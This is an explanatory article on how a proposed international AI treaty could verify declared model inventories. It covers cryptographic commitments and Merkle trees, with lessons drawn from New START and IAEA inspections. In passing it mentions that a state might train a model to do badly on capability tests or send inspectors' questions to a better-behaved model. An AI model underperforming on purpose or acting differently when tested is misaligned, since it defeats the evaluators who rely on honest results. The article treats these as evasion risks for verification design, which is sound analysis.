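# Declared model inventories and committed weights in proposed AI treaty verification

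## What an AI treaty would ask states to declare

A declared model inventory is a proposed way to check whether states comply with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). A state would report which AI models it and its companies hold, and inspectors would check that its data centres run only those models. Several designs add cryptography so that a state can commit to a list before revealing it. Declared inventories come from arms control, in which states have long declared ships, missiles and chemical plants to one another.

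No treaty requires any state to declare its AI models. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that US President Trump and Chinese President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules that states might one day want to check. States could agree to test their most powerful models regularly for dangers to international security, or to withhold a model from wide use until someone can manage its risks. They could also promise other countries access to a particular model, and the recipients would want to know that they were not getting a weaker one. Baker and colleagues argue that most of the work of checking these different rules is the same. Before anyone can test a country's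 models, data and code, someone has to establish which ones it actually used.

### Why models are hard to count

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights and a fairly short program determine what the model does, so anyone who has both has the model. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy has no serial number. Destroying a missile in front of inspectors leaves a country with one fewer, but a country that deletes a model in front of them may still have another copy.

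Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but two with the same chips, cooling and power supply can be doing very different things. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power consumption, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the inspectors. They saw more promise in restricting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. That link is fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the corrections that chips constantly exchange when they train a large model together.

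Such a restriction separates training a model from using one, but it doesn't show which model is being used. The chips behind the slow link could be running a chatbot that passed every safety test or a copy retrained on weapons data, and the traffic and electricity use could be the same in both cases.

Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors tested only a company's public products, they would miss anything the public never sees, such as a model that runs a disinformation campaign or carries out cyberattacks. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors' questions and send them to a better-behaved model, though the questions could be hard to recognise.

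### Hashes, commitments and the two parties

In an inspection, the inspected state, including its companies, must show that it complies, and the inspector checks. The technical literature calls them the Prover and the Verifier. If Chinese officials visit a data centre in Texas, the United States is the inspected state and China is the inspector. The roles reverse when American officials visit a data centre in Guizhou. An international body could also act as inspector, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

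A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a standard procedure computes from any piece of data, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same value. Under SHA-256, a widely used procedure, "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The value is always 64 characters long, even for a 200-gigabyte file of weights, so two parties can confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes. The comparison does not show what the model can do. It also cannot identify a slightly altered copy, because changing even one weight produces an unrelated hash.

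A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data now, so that its owner can reveal the data later and show that it has not changed. Suppose a state has 14 models and wants to fix that number today but disclose it next year. If it published the hash of "14" alone, the inspector could hash every number up to 1,000 and find the match. To prevent this, the state hashes the number together with a long random string and publishes the result. Next year it hands over the number and the string, and the inspector checks that they produce the published hash. The state cannot switch to 11, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash.

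The same method works for a file of weights or a whole list of models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the clearest description of what such a list might contain, in its proposal for a "model registry". Each entry would include the model's fingerprint (a short value that identifies it), its developer's name, the tests run on it and their results, and the total computation used to create it, including the computation for any earlier models used to make it.

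A declaration of this kind can be incomplete or incorrect. Suppose a state holds models A, B, C and D. If it declares only A, B and C but describes each truthfully, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it declares all four but gives a harmless model's hash in place of D's, the declaration lists every model but is incorrect. Commitments help with incorrect entries, because the state must later produce weights that match the hashes it published. They don't help with omissions, because even with perfect cryptography a state can commit to an incomplete list.

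### The four checks

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task of verification into four checks. Their framework covers large-scale activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, and it begins with two declarations: who owns large groups of chips, and what the owners and users do with them. Imagine a state that declares three data centres and reports that the first one serves a model called M to the public. The four checks guard against four different ways of cheating:

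1. **Declared uses are reported accurately.** The state would fail this check if the first data centre in fact served some other model.
2. **Declared uses comply with the rules.** Here the data centre does serve M, as reported, but M lacks a required approval or learned from prohibited biological data.
3. **Declared chips have no undeclared uses.** The state would fail if M occupied two thirds of the chips while the remaining third trained a secret model.
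4. **No chips are hidden.** The state would fail if it had a fourth large data centre that it never mentioned.

If all four claims are true, the state has not broken the rules through any large-scale use of AI chips. In practice, an inspector is never certain of any of them, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a party might accept about 90% confidence.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a state trying to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to evade, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four chances. Effort is therefore best spent on the weakest check. In a made-up example where the checks would catch a violation with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%, the system would catch such a state about 30% of the time, and raising the 95% to 99% would change almost nothing. The rule is approximate because a state could also spread a violation around, with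 some unaccounted chips in a declared data centre and some more in a hidden one, each amount too small to count as large-scale. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each check lower than the threshold in the agreement, for instance at half.

A declared inventory helps most with the first check, because it gives inspectors something definite to compare with the model they find running. It also helps with the second, because without a fixed record of the weights, a state could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one. It helps less with the third, in which inspectors try to account for all the work the chips did. The inventory shows which models the work may legitimately involve, but inspectors still need chip logs, power measurements or other evidence of how much work there was. It does not help with the fourth, finding hidden data centres,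 which depends on chip tracking, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

All four checks concern chips. Baker and colleagues chose chips because electricity has too many other uses to be a good thing to count, and stored data take up too little space. But a stored file of weights uses no chips, so none of the checks would detect it until somebody ran it at scale. Passing all four would therefore establish what a state runs, but not everything it possesses. The framework also mostly excludes small-scale use, although Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

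### What the main proposals would have declared

The proposals differ in whether they focus on chips, computations or models. The oldest, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), concerns training. Chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights from a model's training. Inspectors would then ask developers to match the logged hashes to a declared training run.

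Scher and Thiergart start with the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, while operators kept a registry of what the chips do. Inspectors could check the registry by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

Of these designs, Harack and colleagues' comes closest to a list of permitted models. A state could declare little more than a model's fingerprint and the identity of the machines that will run it. That might be enough to check a simple rule, such as one allowing only models that complied with the training rules to run. They also consider a stricter version that bans models with unknown fingerprints from the governed machines. They acknowledge that neither version would prove anything about computers outside the system. Baker and colleagues would have states declare much more, including the weights, the training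 code, the data from training and use, and intermediate results. The state would submit all this through protected hardware, which would release little more than a verdict on compliance.

The fifth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is written as a treaty text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, published it in November 2025.

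| Proposal | What states would declare | What it would hash or match | Who would inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Training runs, with transcripts | Hashes of weights in chip memory, matched to transcripts | An inspector with access to chips and their logs |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, data centres and a registry of chip activity | Code and weights, matched between testing and deployment | International inspectors on site |
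| Harack and colleagues | Plans and records for training and use; possibly a model registry | Commitments to code, weights and other data | States checking each other through a neutral data centre |
| Baker and colleagues | Ownership of chips; weights, data and code in use | Activity records from chips, network devices or sensors, compared with declared uses | A government body or a third party |
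| Scher and colleagues | Chip clusters, larger training runs and chip workloads | No hashing of weights; inspectors may rerun declared work | A joint technical body, plus the US and China separately |

The treaty text focuses mainly on chips and training runs, without listing models. Under Article V, each party registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It is due within 120 days of the agreement's start, and the party updates it at least every 90 days.

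Article IV covers training, which the draft measures in arithmetic operations. Parties may not conduct a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or use more than 10<sup>23</sup> to further train a model that predates the agreement. Before any run above 10<sup>22</sup>, a party must report the code, the data and the planned amount of computation, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Article VII adds continuous monitoring of chip use, which may require operators to declare their workloads.

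The draft contains a whitelist of training techniques but no list of permitted models. The closest equivalent would be a record of new models trained with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the technical body could build up because it can demand copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. This record would not cover older models.

Scher and colleagues left older models alone for two reasons. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025, and since developers had openly released the weights of many of them, nobody could stop people from using them. They also judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That second reason is weaker now, because models have become far more capable since. Scher and colleagues acknowledge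 in the draft's commentary that once a model exists whose use alone could cause a catastrophe, an agreement has to control use as well as training. To control use, inspectors need to know which model is running.

The draft may need some way to recognise models even to meet its own aims. Its monitoring starts by determining whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. If a party trained a forbidden model in secret and then ran it in a declared data centre, this would look like permitted use of an old model to an inspector who can only tell use from training. The draft lets the technical body choose the monitoring methods, so that body could add a list of hashes for older models without rewriting the treaty, although either the United States or China could veto the change.

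## How arms control lists and identifies weapons

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union began putting long-range missiles on trucks and trains, and nuclear negotiators had to work out how to recognise individual weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), some American critics doubted that the United States could count missiles that moved, and feared that the Soviet Union would stockpile hidden ones. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 therefore recorded the serial number of every mobile missile in a shared database. Its successor, New START, entered into force in 2011 and extended the numbers to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it limited, including missiles in silos and on submarines. The treaties call these numbers unique identifiers.

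### One missile's path through New START

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes how the United States and Russia exchanged databases of their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. They renewed all of the data every six months. Between renewals, they reported most changes within five days.

When Russia built a new solid-fuel missile, it had to tell the United States the missile's type, its identifier and the factory's coordinates at least 48 hours before the missile left the factory. This gave the United States a chance to watch it leave by satellite. A journey between declared sites could last no more than 30 days. When the missile reached its base, Russia reported the new location. It reported again when technicians put the missile on a launcher, because the missile then counted as deployed, and if they took it off for repairs. At any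 time, the United States had a list of the identifiers that belonged at each site.

Each country marked its own weapons with whatever technology it chose, but could not change an identifier after reporting it. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. Inspectors could not see the number on a missile inside a silo or a sealed canister, so the owner displayed a copy outside. For submarine missiles, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013) allowed the copy to be on a sign attached to a stand or cone beside the hatch.

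An inspector might therefore read a number on a traffic cone without seeing the missile it belonged to. A dishonest state could also have painted one number on two missiles. The number was useful because inspectors had other evidence too. The database listed one location for each number, so finding the same number elsewhere would have exposed the duplicate, and inspectors could measure missiles to check that they were the declared type.

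New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, covered places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges, and could also confirm that a country had destroyed or converted a weapon. A Type One inspection of a missile base went as follows:

1. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people would arrive, without naming the base.
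2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named it.
3. Within one more hour, the host stopped anything large enough to hold a missile from leaving the base.
4. The host brought the team to the base within 24 hours of the leader's choice and stated how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
5. The leader chose one deployed missile, and the team counted its warheads under covers that hid their design. The team could also read that missile's identifier and those of all the undeployed missiles at the base.

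The host had to state the warhead numbers before it knew which missile the leader would choose, so giving a false number for any missile was risky. Emptying the base beforehand would not have helped the host, because if fewer than half of the base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the leader could pick another site or go home without using up an inspection.

New START allowed fewer short-notice inspections than the 28 a year permitted under START, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) argues that little was lost, because each Type One inspection accomplished as much as two earlier ones and American inspectors had 35 sites to cover instead of about 70.

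New START dropped one check that is relevant to AI, the permanent monitoring of missile production. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years under an earlier treaty and watched every truck that left. START also provided for monitoring at Votkinsk. By 2010 the United States was less worried about hidden missiles, because it had tracked Russia's mobile missiles entering and leaving service for 15 years and Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year. Nobody has kept a comparable count of AI models, so a first inventory could not rely on such a record.

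The New START verification system is no longer operating. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States and Russia made eighteen visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. As of December, there were no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they announced only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

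### Why one unlisted item is enough

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If a country had 710, an inspector relying on a count alone would have had to find at least 701 of them to prove a violation. With a complete list of identifiers, an inspector could have proved one by finding a single missile that was not on the list, unless the country was still within the five days it had to report a recent change.

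An accusation based on totals can be much weaker than one about a particular missile. After Russia's suspension, the US State Department judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that this assessment came from satellites and other national intelligence, without inspections. The United States could not point to a particular missile.

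The chance of finding an unlisted item depends on where it is. If one in twenty of the missiles open to inspection is unlisted, an inspector who reads 20 identifiers at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one unlisted missile, since 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64. Reading 45 identifiers raises the chance to about 90%. But if the state keeps all its unlisted missiles in a secret warehouse, reading identifiers at declared bases will never reveal them.

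The list still makes cheating harder when a state hides missiles. The state has to keep them away from its declared bases, and it risks discovery whenever it moves one there. A declared inventory of models would work much the same way. A state that wanted to run a secret model on thousands of chips would have to build a secret data centre or risk an inspector finding the model in a declared one.

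For this to work, the treaty has to make leaving a model off the list a violation in itself, so that inspectors do not have to show that the unlisted model is dangerous. It also needs a clear rule about which models belong on the list. Developers produce huge numbers of small and experimental models, and no state would agree to register them all. If only models above some size or amount of training had to be listed, finding an unlisted one would start an argument about whether it was above the threshold. New START had less of this problem with missiles because it named the existing types it covered.

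A finding that requires little judgement may also be easier to act on. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, so no government has to make the accusation.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

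START and New START relied on the two countries to inspect each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead sends international inspectors to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the agency receives an inventory from each facility that lists the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material. The agency compares the inventory with what its inspectors find on site.

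Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on whether declarations were correct. In Iraq, they regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and found no sign that any was missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the enrichment work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not visited. In June 1991, a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

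The IAEA's agreement with Iraq had covered all the nuclear material in the country, but the agency had mostly checked what Iraq declared. It then began to look for omissions as well. In 1997 its board approved a model for a voluntary additional agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry and research, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They must also give inspectors access to more places, where the inspectors can wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles left by enrichment or reprocessing.

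A false declaration can also help inspectors discover what it leaves out. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency's chemical analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions. The inspectors knew the account was false because it did not fit the samples, even though they had not found any hidden plutonium. Inspectors under an AI treaty could look for similar contradictions between the models a state declares and the work its chips have done.

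According to Krawec, the IAEA now compares what states report with what its own inspectors collect and with other material such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The most direct lesson from Iraq for AI is that inspectors who check only declared models in declared data centres could repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha. Some of the remedies would be harder to copy, because a model leaves no radioactive dust. Krawec's equivalent of the nuclear inventory is a list of the hardware in a data centre, including its chips, storage and cooling systems. Krawec rates even this low for feasibility, because it would need a central body with the power to demand the information.

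### Recognising a warhead without seeing its design

New START inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, and did not have to establish that a warhead was real. Even a re-entry vehicle with a conventional warhead counted towards the limit. Inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object declared as non-nuclear, such as a decoy, was non-nuclear.

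A treaty on dismantling warheads would need more verification, because a state could hand over a dummy and keep the real weapon. Detailed radiation measurements would expose the dummy, but they would also reveal secrets about how a genuine warhead works. Weapons laboratories and academic researchers have developed two ways to detect a dummy without revealing those secrets.

One way to check that an object is a warhead is to measure an attribute, a property that any real warhead of the relevant kind should have. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to check whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. An information barrier, consisting of electronics between the detector and the display, would hide the measurements and show the inspector only a green or red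 light. However, a lump of suitable plutonium could pass these checks without being a warhead.

In the other approach, inspectors compare the object with a template, a reference warhead that they already believe is genuine. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording any secret measurement. For example, about 300 of the neutrons fired through the reference warhead might reach a particular detector. The inspected state knows this figure and secretly preloads the detector with about 700 counts. A matching warhead brings the total to about 1,000, which both sides agreed in advance, so the inspector learns nothing about the 300. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through would give about 1,150. To stop the state from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors to use on the reference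 and which on the object under test.

If the reference used to make a template is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking the reference at random from missiles on active duty, since a state would weaken its own forces by putting dummies there.

For AI, the equivalent of matching a warhead to a template is comparing hashes, which lets an inspector check, without seeing the weights, whether the declared model is running. As with warheads, the reference may be unrepresentative, because a state could declare a harmless model that it hardly uses. Inspectors could adapt the solution used for warheads by choosing their reference from chips that are serving real users and running the safety tests on that copy. A warhead template has to allow for small differences in manufacturing, whereas any change to a model's weights changes the hash, so altered copies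 of a model need their own rules.

Attributes correspond to limits on what a model can do. A rule might forbid any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, whoever trained it and whatever its hash. Ideally, the inspector would need only a test result. This is harder than weighing plutonium, which has a definite mass, because a model's score depends on the questions, the tools it can use and the tester's skill. The warhead equipment also had to show that something was present, whereas a capability limit requires evidence that something is absent. New START's use of radiation detectors on decoys is therefore the closer comparison. A cheating state might have tried to shield a warhead so that no radiation got out, just as it might train an AI model to do badly on the tests.

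### Where models differ from missiles

A missile's identifier belongs to one object, but every exact copy of a model has the same hash. Ten thousand copies of a declared model would all match one entry in the inventory, so the inventory could not show how many copies existed or whether somebody had taken one abroad. Limiting the number or location of copies by treaty would require tracking the chips that run them, which are physical objects with serial numbers.

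A hash is harder to falsify than a number painted on a missile, because a state cannot give a secret model the hash of a declared one. This holds only if the inspector can be sure the hash was computed from the weights in use.

Model weights are easier to hide than missiles because they are smaller and can be moved or changed faster. New START inspectors only needed to look inside containers and buildings large enough to hold a missile or another item they were inspecting, but no size limit would work for a file of weights. Movement at a base was frozen one hour after inspectors named it, which left little time to move a missile. In a data centre, an operator can send a 200-gigabyte file over a 10-gigabit connection in less than three minutes and then overwrite the original. The treaty's five-day deadline for reporting changes would also be far too long, because a training run can alter the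 weights thousands of times in that time. The inventory would have to cover versions saved at agreed points or put into use, and inspectors would need records made before they arrived.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a database covering 33 arms-control treaties. They recommend continuous monitoring of computing as the main check on AI, with visits to investigate anything unusual. They also expect inspection rules to need constant revision. They estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely lasted since 1997.

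New START limited deployed warheads and not those in storage, but it is a weak precedent for leaving stored models out of an AI agreement, because stored warheads take time to load. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks, while adding warheads to its submarines would take many months. A stored model can be running within minutes, so a treaty that ignored stored weights would give the other side almost no warning.

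The two countries also accepted a degree of openness that may be difficult to repeat with AI. Under New START, they gave each other identifiers and exact coordinates that they withheld from the public. A state may not want a rival to know that a particular model even exists, which is one reason to commit to an inventory cryptographically before revealing any of it.

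## Committing to a list of models without revealing it

American negotiators have asked North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and the location of every weapon. If North Korea did so and the talks collapsed, the United States would have a list of targets. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a scheme to avoid this risk. North Korea would commit to its complete list at the start, then reveal it site by site as the talks progressed. Despite the name "escrow", no third party holds the list. North Korea keeps it and publishes a single hash of it, short enough to fit on a piece of paper.

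### A leaf for every point on the map

If North Korea hashed the whole list at once, it would later have to reveal all of it or none, because nobody can check one entry against a hash of the whole list. Philippe and colleagues therefore use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits the owner to the whole list but lets the owner reveal any one entry without the others.

Suppose there are four sites. The state hashes each site's entry to get four values, called leaves. It hashes the first two leaves together and the last two together, then hashes those two results together to get the top value, or root, which it publishes. To show later that Site 4 was on the list, the state reveals the entry for Site 4, the leaf for Site 3 and the combined hash for Sites 1 and 2. The inspector recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The inspector sees only two hashes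 from the other three sites, not their entries.

In the North Korean version, every point on a map grid has its own leaf, whether or not anything is there. The grid lines are one minute of arc apart, or roughly a mile, and cover an area seven degrees wide and six degrees high, which makes 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. Each point's column and row, written in binary with nine digits apiece, form an 18-digit key. The corner at column 420 and row 360, for example, has the key 110100100101101000. The key also gives the path from the root of the tree to the point's leaf, with a left turn for each 0 and a right turn for each 1.

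Only about 100 to 200 of the leaves would describe real sites. The rest would commit North Korea to the statement that nothing is there, and an outsider could not tell the two kinds of leaf apart.

This arrangement makes it risky to leave a site out. If American satellites photographed a suspicious building, the United States would name its coordinates and North Korea would have to open the leaf for that point. If the entry described a site, inspectors would visit later to check the details. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection to show that the building was not an undeclared site. It could not add the building after being asked, because that would change the root. The treaty would need to limit the number of these questions, because a country that asked about all 151,200 points would learn the whole map.

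### Layers, dates and a chain of lists

North Korea could also reveal a single site in stages. The outer message for each site contains the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and the hash of an inner message. The inner message gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea might open the outer message during the talks and the inner one just before inspectors arrived.

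The outer message also contains two random numbers. North Korea picks one to stop outsiders from guessing the contents. The inspectors supply the other, and because North Korea could not have known it in advance, it must have built the entry after receiving that number. Publishing the root proves that the entry existed by that day. If inspectors hand over their number on Monday and North Korea publishes the root on Friday, North Korea must have built the entry between those days. This shows only that the hashing was recent, and officials could still have copied the contents from an old and inaccurate file.

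For a list that changes, Philippe and colleagues suggest a new commitment every period. The state signs each commitment digitally so that it cannot later deny having made it. The signature also covers a hash of the previous period's signed commitment, so a state that wanted to rewrite its March list in December would have to replace every commitment since March, and the inspectors would already have copies of the originals.

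States could start such a chain before any treaty exists. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, argue that early commitments would let a nuclear state show the history of particular warheads years later. Early commitments may be even more useful for AI, which has no such record yet. A state or company could start publishing a monthly root now, revealing only what outsiders could infer about its models from the size and timing of the lists.

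### A tree for 40 models

Now suppose that a treaty covers 40 of a state's models. A full binary tree has a number of leaves that is a power of two, so the state builds one with 64 leaves, of which 24 are empty. An entry could have the same two layers as an entry for a nuclear site:

| Layer | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | Secret random value | Stops outsiders from guessing the entry |
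| Outer | Inspectors' random number | Shows that the entry is recent |
| Outer | Status: in service, stored, deleted or empty | Lets inspectors ask about broad categories first |
| Outer | Hash of the inner message | Fixes the details below |
| Inner | Second secret random value | Keeps the details hidden after the outer layer is open |
| Inner | Hash of the weights | Identifies the exact model |
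| Inner | Hash of the architecture and running code | Shows how the weights fit together and how the system uses them |
| Inner | Training compute | Shows whether the model exceeded a limit |
| Inner | Hash of the parent model's weights | Links the model to any earlier one it came from |
| Inner | Tests and their results | Records what the state claimed about its abilities |

The treaty would have to specify a file format, because storing the same weights in a different order would change the hash. The state could also replace the hash of the weights with the root of a second Merkle tree, built over pieces of the file. Inspectors could then check one piece without receiving the rest. A 200-gigabyte file split into one-megabyte pieces would give a tree with 200,000 leaves and a depth of 18. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a commitment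 of this general kind, called a vector commitment, to fix a model before checking its answers.

Suppose the state wants to show that it listed a particular model, and that the model's entry is at leaf 22, counting from 0. It opens the entry and supplies six hashes:

| Hash supplied | Leaves it covers |
|---|---|
| First | 23 |
| Second | 20 and 21 |
| Third | 16 to 19 |
| Fourth | 24 to 31 |
| Fifth | 0 to 15 |
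| Sixth | 32 to 63 |

The inspector hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of the six hashes, combines that result with the second, and so on. The final result should equal the root that the state published. The six hashes take up 6 × 32 = 192 bytes. Because each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, a list of a million models would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

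The inspector should reject any proof with more than six hashes. Otherwise the state could use one leaf as the root of another tree, hide more models under it, and reveal one of them only if somebody caught the state running it.

The cryptography requires little computation. An ordinary server could hash 40 files of 200 gigabytes in a few hours, and building the tree would take a fraction of a second. Checking whether the entries are true is harder, because a state can commit to a false figure for training compute as easily as to a true one. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the link between a model and its training by rerunning parts of the training, then comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the weights in use.

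Inspectors also cannot use a commitment to force a state to open entries. If the state withdrew from the treaty, they would have only the root and the entries they had already seen. This limit makes the scheme acceptable to North Korea, but it also lets a cheating state claim to have lost the random values for an entry it wanted to hide. A treaty would therefore have to treat failure to open an entry as a violation.

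### Why every entry needs its own random value

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, applies a simpler form of the 2019 design to missile silos. In its example, a state with 300 silos promises to put missiles in no more than 100. The state publishes the names of all 300, along with hashes of the names of 200 silos that it says are empty. Every six months it opens one of those 200, chosen at random, for commercial satellites to photograph.

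Anyone could hash 300 known names and match the results to a published list of plain hashes, so Patton and Podvig attach a random number to each name before hashing it. The numbers in their illustration have ten digits, which is too short for a real list. A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could try all three trillion combinations of 300 silos and ten billion numbers in five minutes. The illustration also shortens each hash to eight characters, which would let the state cheat by finding, for almost any silo, a ten-digit number that gave the published value. A real list would need full-length hashes and random numbers of at least 128 bits, or about 39 digits.

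How easily an inspector could identify an entry from a plain hash depends on what the entry contains. Anyone can download a public model and hash its weights, so an inspector could spot it on a list of plain hashes. A secret model's weights are impossible to guess, so their hash reveals nothing while they stay secret. If they leaked, anyone could check whether the state had listed them. An empty entry is the easiest to guess, since it contains only the word "empty". Without random values, an inspector could count the 24 empty leaves it had hashes for and work out the length of the list.

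Each entry needs its own random value, because the state would disclose a shared one when it opened the first entry. In the example with 40 models, the proof for leaf 22 includes the hash of leaf 23. If both entries used the same random value, the inspector could then test guesses about leaf 23 against that hash. The inner message needs its own value for the same reason.

### Choosing which entries to open

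North Korea might want to choose the order in which it reveals its sites, starting with those the United States already knows about. Philippe and colleagues point out that the United States would gain more confidence if the sites were chosen at random. For a list of 40 models, if 4 entries are false and inspectors would recognise a false entry once they saw its details, opening ten entries at random gives them about a 70% chance of finding at least one. If the state chooses the order, it can leave the four false entries until last, so the first 36 inspections will find nothing wrong.

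Both sides have to trust the random choice. Patton and Podvig propose a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes an unpredictable number every 30 or 60 seconds. They favour one at the University of Chile, which draws on sources such as earthquake readings and data from Santiago's public transport. The state announces in advance which number it will use, and everyone can see which entry that number selects. The selection takes place a day before the demonstration, which they judge is too late to remove a missile. A state could use the same beacon to date its list of models, by putting the latest number into every entry instead of a number from the inspectors.

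Random choice works less well if the state can list the same item more than once. Suppose the state in the silo example secretly loads 150 silos, which leaves only 150 empty when it needs 200 for its list. If it lists 50 loaded silos as empty, each demonstration has a 25% chance of exposing it. It would do better to list 50 of the empty silos twice. Patton and Podvig have the state reveal two entries each time, partly to catch such duplicates, but a single draw has only about a one in 400 chance of revealing the same silo twice. Detection becomes more likely if the state keeps the same list for years, because observers can compare all the entries revealed so far. The map of North Korea does not have this problem, since each point has exactly one leaf.

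Padding the list is even easier with models, because a state can make a new model by changing a few weights in an old one. If one of 40 listed models breaks the rules, an inspector who opens a random entry has a 2.5% chance of finding it. If the state adds 960 trivial variants of the other models, the chance falls to 0.1%. Inspectors would therefore do better to pick chips at random and ask which models those chips are running, so that a model's chance of selection depends on how much the state uses it.

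### When a hash function fails

Some lists would have to remain secret and unalterable for decades, and hash functions do not always stay secure that long. If somebody finds a way to recover the data from a hash, inspectors could read entries that the state has not revealed. Somebody might also find a way to produce two inputs with the same hash, known as a collision. The state could then prepare a true entry and a false, harmless one that share a hash, publish that hash, and later reveal whichever entry it preferred.

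Finding a collision for a 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, and working backwards from the hash to its input takes about 2<sup>256</sup>. Neither is feasible, so the danger comes from flaws in the hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Cryptographers had expected such a collision for many years. As of 2019, Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to work backwards from a hash made with any function recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

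A collision method discovered in 2035 would not necessarily let a state change a list from 2030. The state would need a second entry that matched a hash it had already published, which is much harder than creating two matching entries. The risk is greater if the state's codebreakers already knew the method in 2030 and kept it secret.

The inspectors' random number offers some protection against this if it comes at the beginning of each entry. The state cannot start looking for a collision until it has the number, and inspectors could wait until a few hours before the deadline to supply it. If the number came at the end, the state could find two colliding openings months in advance and add the same number to both. The entries would still collide because functions such as SHA-256 process data from beginning to end.

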